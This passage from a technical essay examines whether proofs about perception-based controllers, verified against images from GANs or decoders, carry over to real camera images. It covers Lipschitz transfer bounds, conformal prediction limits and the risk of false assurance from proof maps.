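With $\varepsilon=0.25$ metres, $L=2$ metres per unit of image distance and $r=0.5$, the error on the real image is at most 1.25 metres, five times the proved tolerance. An $r$ of 0.5 is a reasonable match. In a 16 × 16 image it corresponds to a typical difference of eight brightness steps per pixel, and the taxiing generators in the table have similar distances.

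Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.25 metres on real images requires proving an error of at most $0.25-Lr$ on generated ones. With $L=2$, this is impossible once $r$ exceeds 0.125, which corresponds to two brightness steps per pixel. If the greyscale braking network also had $L=2$, $Lr$ would be 11.9 metres for a typical image from the GAN and 10.7 metres for one from the world model. The world model's much higher SSIM hardly helps, because the bound depends only on pixel distance.

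The value $L=2$ is an illustration. One can compute a valid $L$ for many networks by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, but the result is usually far too high. Using the verifier to check every image within $r$ of a generated one would be more precise. However, this would add an input for every pixel, and the approach is feasible only because the input space is small.

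If the nearby generated image belongs to a configuration whose true distance differs from the real image's by up to $m$ metres, the limit becomes $\varepsilon+Lr+m$.

The main obstacle is $r$, which has to hold for every image the camera could record, including those nobody has taken. The recall metric gives a distance for each image in a collection, and the largest is a lower limit on the required $r$. New conditions can require a much larger $r$. For example, a wet patch that brightens half of a 16 × 16 image by 0.3 changes it by a distance of 3.4. If the generator can't produce wet patches, $Lr$ could be 6.8 metres. The network may handle the patch well, but the bound can't show this because $L$ is set by the network's strongest response to any change.

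### What statistical bounds can add

Conformal prediction replaces the unknown maximum with a limit that most new images will respect. For the lane marker, it works as follows:

1. Take $N$ new photographs with known configurations, and compute the distance $r_i$ from each to the closest generated image.
2. Sort the distances and pick the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 99 photographs and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 95th smallest.
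3. The distance for the next photograph exceeds this value with a probability of at most $\alpha$, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

Putting this value into the transfer bound gives an error limit that holds with a probability of at least 95%. Anyone who knows the true distance in each photograph can get such a limit more easily, by computing the perception network's error on each photograph and applying the same procedure to the errors. In proved cells, the error on photograph $i$ is at most $\varepsilon+Lr_i$, so the 95th smallest error can't exceed $\varepsilon$ plus $L$ times the 95th smallest $r_i$. The limit computed directly from the errors is therefore never higher than the one from the transfer bound, and it doesn't require a generator, $L$ or a proof.

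The proof still has the advantage of holding in each cell separately, though only for generated images. A conformal limit describes the sample as a whole, so the 5% of photographs that exceed it might all show markers near three metres.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) question whether generative models are valid substitutes for the real environment, and they do not use them. They treat the network's output as the correct value plus an unknown error. They derive limits on this error from recorded runs and combine these limits with known equations of motion to compute reachable sets.

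A single limit would have to hold in the worst states, such as high speeds at which the camera image blurs. They therefore divide the states into regions with separate limits, and use a genetic algorithm to choose regions that keep the reachable sets small. The simplest alternative is to set a separate limit for every time step, but a 95% guarantee over 100 steps then requires a 99.95% guarantee at each step, which takes at least 1,999 runs. In tests on the hill-climbing car and a tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, their reachable sets were significantly smaller than those from a method whose limits vary with time. As with the error models of the previous section, the proof does not cover the perception network itself.

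One can also keep the generator and measure how much its images change the trajectory of the whole control loop. Geng, Zhou and colleagues did this in the first version of their work on decoders without latent variables. They ran the loop twice from each random starting state, once with real images and once with the decoder's, and recorded the largest gap between the two trajectories. They then widened each final reachable set by the 95% limit on this gap and checked whether the widened set still lay inside the goal.

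| Task | 95% limit on the gap | Successful cells proved without the margin | With the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Hill-climbing car | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

In CartPole, the pole must be within 12° of vertical at the end. If the margin of 0.093 applies to the angle in radians, it takes up 5.3° on each side and leaves 6.7°. Part of this loss seems avoidable, because the gap is the sum of the differences in all the state variables, and the method widens each variable by that full sum. About 85% of the CartPole proofs fail when the added guarantee is required, although Geng and colleagues call it a "cherry on top".

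The guarantee is also weaker than it looks on a map of proved cells. Geng and colleagues report one limit per task, so it applies to 95% of random starts from the whole region. The other 5% could fill 180 of CartPole's 3,600 cells, possibly including some that the map shows as proved. As with single images, the recorded runs would also show directly how often the real system reached its goal. The later revision omits the conformal step and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

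Even with the best of these methods, a 95% guarantee allows a violation in one run out of 20. To reduce this to one in a million, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 runs, because with fewer the formula in step 2 gives a position past the end of the list. The runs must also all come from the same conditions as later use, so a sample collected in June, with no snow, would not support a guarantee for snowy conditions.

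The data must also include the true state. A simulator provides it automatically, but on a road someone has to measure it. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) acknowledges this dependence in its own method, which would need further guarantees before use outside simulation. It describes the gap between a known state in simulation and an uncertain one in operation as a challenge for all work on perception-based controllers.

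### Do such proofs give false assurance?

A reader who sees "proved" across most of a map may well mistake it for a claim about real roads. The risk is greatest when the generator and the perception network were trained on the same images. If those images include no snow, the network may fail in snow, and the generator can't produce the images that would reveal the failure. A specification that relies on a recogniser is weakened in the same way if the recogniser misses faded stop signs.

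Cai and colleagues concede that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they say the method still allows analysis beyond simulations and tests. This is true in the sense that a proof covers all the generated images in a cell, while tests cover a sample. Whether a proof also gives us more information about the real system depends on the generator.

Some evidence suggests that such proofs can carry over to real images. On the three tasks in the table above, every cell that the verifier approved with the decoder also passed all 100 test runs with the real images, even without the conformal margin. However, simple program-drawn images like these are about as easy to imitate as images can be. The GAN's contradictory results on the hill-climbing task may even be a case of false assurance. If the verifier approved every cell, as the scores imply, a third of those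 cells failed with the real images.

Another reply is that generators help people find failures. A counterexample gives an engineer a place to point a camera, and one photograph can confirm the failure, though no number of photographs can confirm a proof. I think this is right, but it mostly supports searching the generator's images, which doesn't require a verifier. Fijalkow and Gupta considered a full check of their robustness property infeasible, but a simple search took less than a minute to find pairs of similar latent values whose images got different labels. In the complete braking map, the search by simulation found all 3,464 failing cells, most of them through random sampling. The verifier added a proof that the other cells contain no failures among the generated images.

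Defenders can also say that a proof makes its assumptions explicit. A report of 99% accuracy on a test set also relies on the assumption that the test images resemble later ones, which readers easily forget. The theorem's statement includes the generator, the range of configurations, the latent range and the tolerance. But some of these are much easier to dispute than others. An engineer can object that a sun height between 0° and 90° leaves out the night, but nobody can object in the same way to a range of −0.01 to 0.01 for four unnamed latent variables, or to the weights of a GAN.

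Akinwande and colleagues write that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model is faithful. This is a reasonable warning, but readers could take it to mean that safety increases in proportion to the model's score. An SSIM of 0.713 rather than 0.449 means that the generated images are better, but not that the theorem applies to any particular share of real images.

The objection seems to me decisive against presenting a proof map alone as evidence that a vehicle is safe. It is much weaker when engineers use the map during development, because they can investigate failed proofs and use successful ones to help interpret later failures. Suppose the network is wrong by one metre on a photograph from a cell that was proved with a tolerance of 0.25 metres. If $L=2$, the transfer bound implies that the photograph is at least $(1-0.25)/2=0.375$ away from every image the generator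 can draw for that configuration. The engineer can then use the photograph to identify what is missing from the generator's training data.
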